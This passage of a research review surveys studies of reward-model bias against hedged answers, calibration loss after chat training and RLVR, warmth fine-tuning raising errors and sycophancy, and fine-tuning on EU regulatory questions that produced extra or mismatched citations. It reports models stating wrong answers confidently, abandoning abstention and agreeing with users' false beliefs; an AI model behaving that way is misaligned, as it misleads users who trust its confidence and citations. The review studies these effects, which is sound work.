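Reward models, like human raters, tend to favor assertive answers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set in which one answer of each pair is known to be better. They added a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and gave the reward models an explanation of the scale. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy of an answer above the low-confidence copy of the same answer, for both the better and the worse answers.

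In a harder version, the added lines gave low confidence for the better answer and high confidence for the worse one. The reward models scored the worse answer higher much more often than they did without these lines. The bias also appeared in a model trained with DPO, whose probabilities imply a reward.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) repeated a version of this test, in which a number at the end of an answer expresses confidence, and added a more natural version that expresses it in words. The study tested five reward models, one of which led a public ranking at the time. Each answer appeared in a direct form ("The answer is ...") and in a hedged form that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and from three other sets covering general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics.

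Fein and colleagues argue that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. Every model they tested preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones overall. On MMLU, the top-ranked model, Skywork-Llama-8B, preferred the hedged wrong answer in only 2.4 per cent of pairs. Only one model, from the Allen Institute for AI, preferred hedged wrong answers on any individual question set, choosing them 62.6 per cent of the time on one set of general-knowledge questions.

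The penalty for hedging was large enough to push correct answers below wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy in ranking the two fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for an old and generally inaccurate model to 30.6 points for a small recent one. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one only 46.3 per cent of the time, which is below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

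This preference hardly depended on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer in 99.7 per cent of pairs for MMLU questions that it ranked correctly without hedges, and in 98.6 per cent for questions that it ranked wrongly. A useful penalty on hedging would be much weaker where the model's rankings were unreliable.

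Reward models' bias against hedging probably comes partly from the raters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces it to preference datasets in which people mark down expressions of uncertainty. But reward models can also exaggerate what raters like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares four reward models with human judgements and reports that the models favoured jargon and vague statements far more than people did. The models' preference for clearly structured answers was closer to that of people.

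The tests cover only hedges, such as "I'm not entirely sure", which express doubt about an answer. A condition such as "or 4 if the adult weighs less than 50 kg" is part of the answer, and a reward model could reward it even if it penalises hedges. For regulated content, how the model treats conditions matters at least as much as how it treats hedges.

### Removing the penalty on hedging

Fein and colleagues could largely remove the penalty without retraining the reward models. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The method has three steps:

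1. Collect the hidden states for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, and average each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that corresponds to hedging.
3. For every new answer, remove the part of its hidden state that lies along p, then calculate the score from what remains.

In symbols, the corrected hidden state is

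h′ = h − (p · h)p

where p · h measures how far the hidden state h points along the hedging direction. In a toy model with two numbers, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). The model can no longer use the first number to lower the score of a hedged answer, but the second is unchanged.

After the correction, the average penalty for a hedged correct answer was close to zero in all five models, between −3.6 and 1.8 points. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged correct answer to the direct wrong one 73.0 per cent of the time, up from 46.3. It still preferred direct answers in 65.4 per cent of pairs when it could identify the right one, but in only 33.7 per cent when it could not. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test of reward models, stayed at 70.1 per cent.

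These results suggest that the penalty is fairly simple and separable from the models' ability to recognise good answers. The same treatment worked less consistently for labels of low, medium or high confidence. At full strength, it roughly doubled the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness in one model, from 0.18 to 0.39, but reduced it in another from 0.35 to 0.13. In the second model, the removed direction apparently contained useful information about how confident to be.

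The method also failed for sycophancy, where removing agreement with users' mistakes tended to remove agreement with their correct answers too. Even simpler biases may be hard to correct, since *Reward Bias Substitution* finds that correcting one can strengthen another. A correction can also overshoot. Recent reward models, trained on data curated to remove a preference for length, tend to penalise long answers. The Allen Institute model ranked a correct mathematics answer above a wrong one 81.2 per cent of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56.2 per cent when it was padded.

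### What the scores imply for accuracy

Reward models also favour correct answers, so training on a biased reward can increase accuracy and overconfidence together. Leng and colleagues trained two chat models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with a standard reinforcement learning method called PPO. Compared with the same models after SFT, standard PPO generally improved accuracy but worsened calibration. The training prompts did not ask for confidence scores, so the models had not simply learned to write a high number because it earned a reward.

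Leng and colleagues then changed the reward in two ways. One was to train the reward model further, so that it preferred high confidence on the better answer of each pair and low confidence on the worse one. The other left the reward model alone and adjusted its score during training:

new reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer with its confidence statement removed, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. High confidence raises the reward only when the answer scores above the average. If the average is 1.0, an answer that scores 1.5 gets a reward of 1.9 when the model states 90 per cent confidence and 1.2 when it states 20 per cent. An answer that scores 0.5 gets 0.1 at 90 per cent confidence and 0.8 at 20 per cent.

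Both changes improved calibration over standard PPO at similar or higher accuracy. On school mathematics problems, for example, the retrained reward model cut Llama 3 8B's calibration error by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. Neither method needs an answer key, which is convenient for subjects where marking is difficult. Without one, though, they match confidence to the reward model's rating of an answer. If the reward model rates a polished misstatement of a rule highly, the training will encourage the chat model to be confident in it.

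Fein and colleagues' study and those of votes and citations found that common rewards favour confident answers and that ordinary users favour answers that look sourced. None of these studies involved training a chat model, so they do not show that training on such rewards makes a model give more false answers. Leng and colleagues' results are a counterexample to any claim that accuracy must fall.

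Little of this evidence concerns regulated content. The largest topics in Search Arena were technology comparisons, market analysis and entertainment characters, and health questions were much less common. SciArena had voters from healthcare, but they asked about research papers, not official guidance or product information. Leng and Fein both used MMLU, which includes professional exam questions in law and medicine, but its multiple-choice format tests whether a model picks the right option, not whether it drops an exception while explaining a rule. One warning sign comes from safety topics, a neighbouring area, where the Tülu 3 reward model's preference for faithful summaries is weaker (discussed later).

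A more direct test would be to show raters pairs like the plain and polished answers about Dolvarin, and give only half of them the leaflet. If the raters with the leaflet still chose the polished answer, giving raters better documents would not fix the reward, and developers would need raters who check each condition. If they chose the plain answer instead, supplying the source during rating would be an easy improvement.

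## Accuracy and confidence before and after chat training

When Leng and colleagues trained two small chat models on a biased reward, both accuracy and overconfidence rose. Many developers publish both a base model and its chat version, so researchers can check whether released models show the same pattern.

### How calibration can worsen while accuracy improves

Suppose a model answers 100 questions before chat training and the same 100 afterwards. The numbers here are invented.

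| Stage | Average confidence of the group | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 95% | 40 | 36 (90%) | 5 points |
| Before | 70% | 40 | 26 (65%) | 5 points |
| Before | 40% | 20 | 8 (40%) | 0 points |
| After | 95% | 80 | 64 (80%) | 15 points |
| After | 70% | 20 | 10 (50%) | 20 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the group's share of the answers:

before: 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 points

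after: 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 20 = 16 points

After chat training, the model gets 74 answers right, up from 70. But it also makes 16 mistakes at 95 per cent confidence, up from 4. Someone who double-checks only the answers the model is less confident about would miss four times as many errors.

### Base models and their chat versions

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found almost exactly this pattern when they tested six pairs of base and chat models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to each answer letter. They ran the chat models with and without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's.

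| Average of six models | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 6.2 points |
| Chat model, plain prompt | 71.8% | 19.3 points |
| Chat model, chat template | 72.9% | 22.0 points |

On average, chat training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points, and the template added a little to both. The effects varied widely between models. With plain prompts, ECE rose from 5.7 to 8.0 points for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 6.2 to 38.4 points for Gemma 3 4B. Chat training doesn't have to seriously damage calibration, and the extent of the damage seems to depend on the model or the training recipe.

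The chat models were also worse calibrated when they had to express their confidence as a percentage or in words such as "high". This conflicts with Terranova and colleagues, who found that instruction tuning improved confidence put into words. The results may differ because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options in turn, so a model that rated every option highly did badly.

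Part of the overconfidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. Models were 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer, depending on the measure, when it appeared as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. When each of the four options appeared as their own answer, their confidence in the options added up to between 198 and 315 per cent, although only one could be right. GPT-5.2, a commercial model, showed the same bias. A developer can therefore get a better estimate of how likely a model's answer is to be right, without retraining, by moving the answer into a user message before asking the model for the estimate.

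On questions without answer options, chat models did worse on accuracy too. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Accuracy fell in every pair, by 7.6 to 10.7 points. ECE rose from 2–10 points to 26–40, and errors made with at least 95 per cent confidence became 10 to 35 times as common.

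That last figure overstates the change in risk, because chat models are also confident more often when they are right. For Mistral 7B, the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from 4 per cent (97 of 2,475) to 25 per cent (1,366 of 5,499). For Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 3 to 11 per cent. Even so, a firm that released only answers above 95 per cent confidence would pass on far more errors with the chat models.

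The test format probably explains part of the disagreement about accuracy. On MMLU, a model only has to choose a letter, and chat training gives it practice at following such instructions. On open questions, it has to recall a name, and the scoring looks for that name in the output, so an abstention counts as an error. The prompts may also have favoured the base models, because theirs began with example questions and answers.

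Huang and colleagues attribute most of the confident errors to changes in the models themselves, but by their counts the chat template plays a larger role than this suggests. In a separate run, removing the template cut Mistral 7B's confident errors from 1,630 to 864, compared with 63 for the base model. For Llama 3 8B, the number fell from 637 to 108, compared with 18 for the base model. The template therefore accounts for about half of Mistral's increase over its base model and 85 per cent of Llama's, and training accounts for the rest.

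When the chat models answered the same questions ten more times, 68 per cent of the confident errors recurred with the same false name. This undermines a common check that treats disagreement between repeated answers as a sign of invention. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the check scored 0.78 at separating right from wrong answers for base models and 0.51 for chat models. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard of asking twice uses the same idea and did help frontier models, so the problem may be smaller in stronger systems.

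Huang and colleagues also followed one Llama model through SFT, DPO and RLVR. SFT narrowed the range of answers the model treated as plausible, and preference training widened the lead of its top answer over the others, even when that answer was wrong. The DPO formula predicts this widening when raters always agree. When Huang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with a cap on this lead, set according to the model's uncertainty, its confident errors fell by up to 35 per cent compared with standard DPO.

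### What RLVR does to abstention and confidence

If every problem used in RLVR has a solution, "I don't know" never earns a reward, so by the scoring argument, we should expect the model to learn to guess.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters abstained less often on unanswerable questions after reinforcement finetuning. They finetuned the models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then gave them questions with no answer, such as a problem with a necessary number removed. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30 per cent of the time before finetuning and 8 per cent afterwards. The other three models ended at 0 or 1 per cent.

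The remedy was to replace a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions and reward the model for abstaining on them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then abstained on 85 per cent of the unanswerable word problems, and its accuracy on school mathematics was 85 per cent, compared with 90 after ordinary RLVR. It also abstained on 99 per cent of a set of unanswerable factual questions, although the unanswerable training problems were all mathematical. This last result is hard to interpret because the tests included no answerable factual questions. The model may have learned to recognise unanswerable factual questions, or to abstain on factual questions in general. The same problem applies to other rewards for abstention, covered later.

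*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reviews the wider evidence and argues that RLVR suppresses abstention and amplifies confident errors. The paper's own results on factual questions are more mixed. Accuracy and ECE in this table cover only questions that all the compared models attempted, and confidence is as stated by the models.

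| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, chat version | 1,136 | 12.5% | 59.8 points |
| The same size after SFT on reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 69.2 points |
| The same size after reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 68.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B, chat version | 2,492 | 17.4% | 59.1 points |
| The same size after SFT on reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 64.0 points |
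| The same size after reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 60.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 49.6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 31.7 points |

In the Qwen models, SFT on worked reasoning was enough to remove nearly all abstention. The examples came from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with RLVR, so the SFT models may have copied a habit that RLVR had created. But the table does not show that a model must itself go through reinforcement learning to stop abstaining.

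The evidence that RLVR raises stated confidence is even weaker. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, which is likely when accuracy is this low, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that estimate, the 14B model's confidence was about 72 per cent in the chat version, 80 after SFT and 78 after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's fell from about 77 per cent in V3 to 66 in R1, while accuracy rose. Tu and colleagues cite other studies in which stated confidence stayed high on wrong answers and grew with longer reasoning, but their own figures show no consistent effect of RLVR on stated confidence.

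Confidence scores that are all too high can still be useful if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this ranking before, during and after a model's reasoning. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. The SFT version imitated a larger model's correct solutions, and the RLVR version learned from an answer key. The on-policy distillation version wrote its own solutions while a larger model guided each word.

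Before it began reasoning, the RLVR version gave a problem it could solve a higher confidence score than one it could not solve in only 32 per cent of comparisons, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The figure was 59 per cent for the starting model, 53 per cent for the SFT version and 64 per cent for the distilled version.

After reasoning, the order reversed. Li, Du and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took a majority vote, first among all of them and then among only the most confident tenth. Restricting the vote to the most confident tenth raised the RLVR version's accuracy from 57.4 to 62.8 per cent, but lowered the SFT version's from 59.8 to 54.4 and the distilled version's from 58.5 to 53.5. During reasoning, the SFT version's confidence was the best guide to which solutions to abandon early.

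After RLVR, the model's confidence was therefore still informative, but only once it had started reasoning. If the same holds outside mathematics, a system that used a model's initial confidence to decide which questions need a document search would pick the wrong ones.

### Keeping calibration during RLVR

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, on mathematics alone and found that it became less accurate on other questions. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each problem and rewards those that beat the group's average. Their main test of facts was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. They measured confidence as the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one.

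| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics (MATH) | TruthfulQA | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 48.9% | 10.2 points |
| GRPO without a penalty for change | 61.0% | 35.0% | 21.0 points |
| GRPO with the usual penalty | 51.0% | 48.0% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO with the CARE penalty | 60.0% | 46.5% | 13.2 points |

Many recent recipes drop the Kullback–Leibler penalty for change, described earlier, to get larger gains in mathematics. Without it, a single reward for the whole solution applies to every word, so training strengthens faulty steps that happened to lead to the right result and weakens sound steps in solutions that failed. The usual penalty prevents much of this, but it grows without limit when the new model favours a word that had a very low probability under the reference model, so it also discourages new ways of reasoning.

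CARE compares the new model with a mixture of 80 per cent new model and 20 per cent reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a word a probability of 0.001 and the new model gives it 0.5. The usual penalty for that word depends on log(0.5 ÷ 0.001), or about 6.2. The mixture gives the word a probability of 0.4002, so the CARE penalty depends on log(0.5 ÷ 0.4002), or about 0.22, which is close to the maximum of log(1 ÷ 0.8). CARE's resistance to suppressing words that the reference model considers likely has no such limit.

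In a model with 7 billion parameters, CARE raised the mathematics score from 49.8 to 69.9 per cent and left expected calibration error (ECE) almost unchanged, moving it from 8.9 to 8.6 points. GRPO without a penalty scored 72.4 per cent in mathematics, but its ECE was 14.5 points. The conflict between mathematical skill and calibration is therefore mostly avoidable.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, got a different result with models that were already very overconfident. They trained three Qwen3 models on multiple-choice commonsense questions and on deciding whether a prompt is safe. GRPO lowered ECE in all 12 comparisons, but mainly by making the models more accurate. The models still gave nearly all their answers a probability close to 100 per cent. Plain RLVR seems to damage calibration that starts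 out good, but it doesn't seem able to repair bad calibration.

Two further experiments suggest why. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question from the starting models. In at least 95 per cent of these answers, the model gave its final choice a probability above 0.99, so RLVR had almost no doubtful answers to reinforce. They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning for the opposite conclusion, taken from another question. The model switched its choice in 92 to 100 per cent of cases and was again almost certain. The probability of the final word therefore shows how clearly the reasoning points to a choice, but not whether the reasoning is sound.

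Their calibration-aware method therefore trains that word separately. If the choice is right, training pushes its probability towards 100 per cent. If it is wrong, training pushes all the options towards equal probability, or 25 per cent each when there are four. Ordinary GRPO handles the rest of the answer. For the smallest model on commonsense questions, accuracy was 73.7 per cent, the same as with ordinary GRPO, while ECE fell from 24.4 to 16.0 points. SFT on the correct choices gave an ECE of 7.4 points, but only 68.6 per cent accuracy. The largest drop in accuracy with the calibration-aware method was 2.7 points, for the middle-sized model.

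The method suits questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a payment is exempt from a rule. In an explanation of the rule and its exceptions, no single word's probability could represent the model's confidence.

### Changing only the tone

RLVR and full chat training change a model's skills as well as its style. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tried to change only the tone. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the assistant's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while preserving their meaning and accuracy. They then used SFT on these rewrites to make warm versions of five chat models: Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o.

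The warm models had higher error rates on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on resisting conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase, adjusted for differences between models and tests, was 7.4 points. It grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the warm models' extra errors. The warm models kept their scores in general knowledge and school mathematics, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They declined harmful requests about as often as before. Their answers were shorter, but errors still rose by 7.0 points after adjusting for length. The most important control used the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). Error rates for cold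 versions of three models ranged from 3 points above the originals to 13 points below. Simply instructing models to be warm also raised errors, though less consistently.

Their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), made a stronger claim in its title and included the cold control for only two models. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) replied to that version in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that training on these conversations harms models whatever the tone of the replies, because long casual chats differ so much from test questions. To test this, they trained three models with about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. One version of each model learned from the original replies, and another from warm rewrites.

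| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Llama, original replies | Llama, warm | Qwen, original replies | Qwen, warm | DeepSeek, original replies | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Trivia | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| Medical exam questions | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| School mathematics | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |

On the three factual tests, the models lost an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 after training on the warm ones. Since the models lost about as much without warmth, a higher error rate after warmth training is poor evidence that warmth is the cause, at least for models of this size.

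However, the rebuttal does not explain the cold control's results. If the conversations reduced accuracy, the cold models should have lost accuracy too. Model size could account for the difference, since the cold control used GPT-4o and models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. The amount of training data, which was ten times larger in the rebuttal, could also account for it. A concise style may also improve accuracy and hide some of the damage from the conversations.

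Both comparisons vary more than warmth. Cold replies also differ from warm ones in length and directness, as Ibrahim and colleagues partly concede. A language model produced the warm replies by rewriting the originals, and it may have improved them as well as changed their tone. A better control would have the same model paraphrase every reply in a neutral tone.

Some of the rebuttal's results suggest that warmth has an effect. On trivia, Llama and Qwen each lost 4 points more when trained on warm replies than when trained on the originals. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to be warm cut its trivia accuracy from 73.2 to 62.0 per cent, and forgetting can't explain that drop because an instruction doesn't retrain the model. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues also tested emotional questions, but not on the models trained on the original replies. The larger effects that Ibrahim and colleagues found with sad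 users have therefore not been checked against models trained without the added warmth.

In a second experiment, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues used 4,803 examples that matched the tested tasks more closely. Training on them gave Llama a warm style without lowering its scores on TruthfulQA, trivia and medical questions, so a warm tone does not have to reduce factual accuracy. Most of the examples came from the training portions of datasets like those in the tests, which may have offset some harm to the scores. But warm training lowered all three models' scores on a test of whether they stick to their own beliefs under pressure. Training that used warmth only for emotional support, with a more direct or professional tone elsewhere, gave better scores on that test in every case.

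The evidence supports a narrower causal claim than the one in the preprint's title. Training on warm replies led to more errors than training on cold replies in three fairly large models, but in three small models it did not lead to more errors on average than training on the unedited replies.

### Lower accuracy or worse calibration?

| Comparison | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Base and chat models, multiple choice (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues) | Higher | Worse |
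| Base and chat models, open factual questions (Huang and colleagues) | Lower | Worse |
| RLVR on a base model, no penalty (Li, Cao and colleagues) | Higher in mathematics, lower on TruthfulQA | Worse |
| RLVR on overconfident models (Yaldiz and colleagues) | Higher | Somewhat better, but still overconfident |
| SFT on warm replies (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Lower | Not measured |
| SFT on original replies (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues) | Mostly lower | Not measured |

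Chat training worsens a base model's calibration more consistently than it raises or lowers accuracy. Accuracy tends to rise on tests of skills that the training exercised and to fall on tests of factual recall, which the training often neglected.

A model that has become less accurate needs better training or better documents. If it has only become overconfident, a developer can sometimes correct its confidence afterwards, as Moon did. This works only if right answers still tend to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones, so it can do little for a model that gives nearly every answer 99 per cent confidence.

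None of these experiments isolates a reward for polished or confident answers. Chat training combines many rewards, RLVR rewards correct results, and the tone experiments used SFT without a reward. The medical exam questions come closest to regulated content, but they test recall, not how a model reports a text it has been given.

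## Training experiments on regulatory text

Two training studies from 2026 used regulatory text, unlike the experiments described so far. In the first, on EU financial rules, judge models preferred the answers produced after fine-tuning, but the citations in those answers matched the official answers less well. In the second, on safety and environmental regulations, every training method reduced errors. The results differ mostly because the training examples rewarded different behavior.

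### Well-cited answers about financial rules

Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FinRegQA-EU*, collected 2,138 questions that financial firms had put to two EU regulators, the European Banking Authority and the European Securities and Markets Authority, together with the official answers. They built their training data in four steps:

1. Two models with 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 and Apertus, answered the questions. The prompt named the legal act but did not include its text.
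2. Three judge models compared each answer with the official one and scored it from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness, staying on topic and citation quality.
3. The researchers kept 359 questions on which all three judges preferred the same answer and at least one judge saw a gap of 1.5 points or more.
4. They made the weaker answer worse by swapping the cited law, swapping the cited article, or inserting an invented citation or an invented rule.

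They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on these pairs and tested it on 100 new questions. SFT used only the preferred answers, while DPO used both answers in each pair. They also tried two variants of DPO. Dr. DPO limits the influence of mislabelled pairs, and group robust preference optimisation gives extra weight to groups of examples on which the model does badly. The paper abbreviates the second variant to GRPO, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement learning method of the same name in the RLVR experiments.

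| Training | Judges' overall score | Judged accuracy | Citations per answer | Words per answer | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.959 | about 1.57 | Not reported | about 262 | 0.245 |
| SFT | 2.281 | 1.590 | 5.11 | 300 | 0.181 |
| DPO | 2.085 | 1.589 | 1.59 | 237 | 0.229 |
| Dr. DPO | 2.074 | 1.609 | 1.93 | 223 | 0.223 |
| Group robust | 2.056 | 1.607 | 1.79 | 200 | 0.229 |

A developer who relied on the judges would pick SFT. SFT also beat the untrained model on 68 per cent of the questions, compared with 49 or 50 per cent for the other methods.

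Citation F1 checks citations without a judge model. A program extracts the provisions cited in an answer and those cited in the official answer. Precision is the share of the answer's citations that also appear in the official answer, and recall is the share of the official answer's citations that the model's answer includes. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A citation counts as a match here only if both the law and the article are right.

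One test question was whether the EU's second payment services directive requires strong customer authentication, an extra identity check, when someone pays by invoice with money from a credit line. The official answer is yes, citing Articles 97(1)(b), 4(5) and 4(3) and an annex. The model trained with group robust preference optimisation answered in 24 words that Article 97(1)(b) applies. If the annex is not counted, the model's citations have a precision of 1, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5.

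The SFT model wrote 415 words with seven citations. It cited Article 97(1)(b) but reversed the rule, stating that the article applies where a credit line does *not* cover the funds. If six of its citations are distinct and only Article 97(1)(b) matches, its precision is 1/6, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.22. The judges still gave its answer the higher score for citation quality.

The short, correct answer was also more confident than the SFT answer, which hedged, suggested consulting the regulator and reached only a tentative conclusion. The judges were therefore rewarding length and citations in this case, not certainty.

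### Did the SFT model become less accurate?

Judged accuracy barely changed after SFT, rising by 0.023 points on a five-point scale. The judges agreed fairly well about accuracy, with pairs scoring between 0.68 and 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much less about citation quality, and one pair scored only 0.014.

However, the untrained model had little accuracy to lose. Its average of 1.57 is close to the minimum of 1, which the judges were told to give only to answers that contradict the official one or make up a conclusion. A stronger model, or one given the legal text, could lose more accuracy.

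The measured loss is in citations, and it is narrower than the drop in F1 may suggest, because F1 falls when a model adds wrong citations even if it keeps all the right ones. If official answers cite three provisions on average, the reported figures would imply that an SFT answer contains roughly 0.7 matching citations and 4.4 that don't match, while a DPO answer contains roughly 0.5 and 1.1. With SFT, a lawyer who checked every citation might find the right provision slightly more often, but a customer who trusted the citations would be misled far more often.

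Rakhmasari and colleagues call most of the extra citations hallucinated, but their metric can't establish this because it counts a real and relevant article as an error if the regulator did not cite it. The metric also gives full credit for citing an article even when the answer reverses the article's rule.

Checking whether a cited provision exists is not a good substitute. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, checked the same 400 answers about Ukrainian law against two versions of a database of provisions cited by courts. The smaller version lacked 15 to 21 per cent of the citations, and the larger one lacked 0.1 to 1.1 per cent. Ovcharov looked up 54 of the citations missing from the smaller version, and all were real. A training reward based on an incomplete database would therefore penalize a model for citing real law. Even with a complete database, the reward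 would not detect a real article cited for the wrong rule.

DPO did not improve citations either, with an F1 of 0.229 against the untrained model's 0.245. Separate DPO models, each trained on one kind of corruption, scored 0.251 for swapped laws, 0.231 for swapped articles, 0.230 for invented citations and 0.225 for invented rules. Only the swapped-laws model beat the untrained model, by 0.006.

The study reports no error margins for these scores. If F1 varies between questions with a standard deviation of about 0.3, which is plausible on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard error of an average over 100 questions is about 0.03. The gain from swapped laws and the small loss with ordinary DPO could be due to chance. The drop of 0.064 after SFT is more likely to be real.

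The invented citations may have taught the model little because they were easy to spot. One example refers to Article 731 of a regulation from 2039. Ovcharov had the same problem in a DPO experiment on Ukrainian court decisions, where a model learned to distinguish correct citations from corrupted ones with 99.7 per cent accuracy. About a quarter of the corrupted citations used article numbers above 9000, which no Ukrainian code contains, and half attached a number to an unrelated code, so the model could succeed without knowing which provision applied. Ovcharov recommends using errors that are harder to detect, such as citing a neighbouring article or a provision that had already lapsed.

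### Why imitation added citations

The extra citations probably came from the answers that the SFT model imitated. The judges had chosen each of these as the better of two answers, but the better answer could still be wrong. The two larger models averaged only 1.9 to 2.4 points for accuracy across the two regulators' questions.

An example in the paper suggests how errors got into the data. The preferred answer to a question about payment thresholds cites Article 28(3) of the EU regulation on digital operational resilience, which deals with information technology risks. The instructions for the larger models included this exact citation as an example of the required format, so one of the models may well have copied it. The paper labels the preferred answer as the regulator's, but the answer also contains the phrase "no specific provision identified", which the models were instructed to write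 when they had no source.

Even correct citations in the training data can cause problems if the model doesn't already know the facts behind them. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of limiting SFT examples to what the base model already knows. Keeping only the claims that the model could recall consistently worked best. This reduced invented facts in biographies and other general text and improved the model's refusals. If the same holds for legislation, training a model on precise citations it doesn't already know may teach it to cite precisely without the knowledge to cite correctly.

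Learning new facts can also make a model less accurate about facts it already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan after it learned that the fictional city of Bergadena is in Greece. Teaching it the same fact about a meaningless label, "Loc_fcfb42", had no such effect. The paper attributes the mistakes to interference between similar items. Legislation has many similar items, such as successive versions of one directive, but the experiment did not test them.

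In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) found another reason why SFT may favour the form of a citation over the substance of an answer. SFT gives every token equal weight, and in their housing-law examples, citations took up 81 per cent of the total weight and answers only 5 per cent. Heimann and Jacob tried giving answers, citations and the surrounding prose equal shares instead.

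| Training of Qwen3.5 9B | Answers, trained jurisdictions | Citations, trained jurisdictions | Citations, other jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.752 |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.652 | 0.988 | 0.583 |
| SFT with equal shares | 0.760 | 0.983 | 0.600 |
| SFT on the answer words only | 0.768 | 0.379 | 0.355 |

The answer score measures how well the model tells the two possible answers apart, with 0.5 as chance. The citation scores measure how often it picks the right citation from ten options. Ordinary SFT made the model almost perfect at citing the laws it had studied but considerably worse at citing those of other jurisdictions. Equal shares improved its learning of the answers but didn't prevent most of that damage. A firm that fine-tunes a model on one country's rules should therefore also test it on those of the other countries its customers ask about.

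### Pairs that differ in one detail

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, gave models the regulations and asked whether a described facility complied with them. Their study therefore tests source fidelity more directly than the one on financial rules, where the models had to answer from memory. It distinguishes five kinds of error:

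| Kind of error | Regulation | Faulty answer |
|---|---|---|
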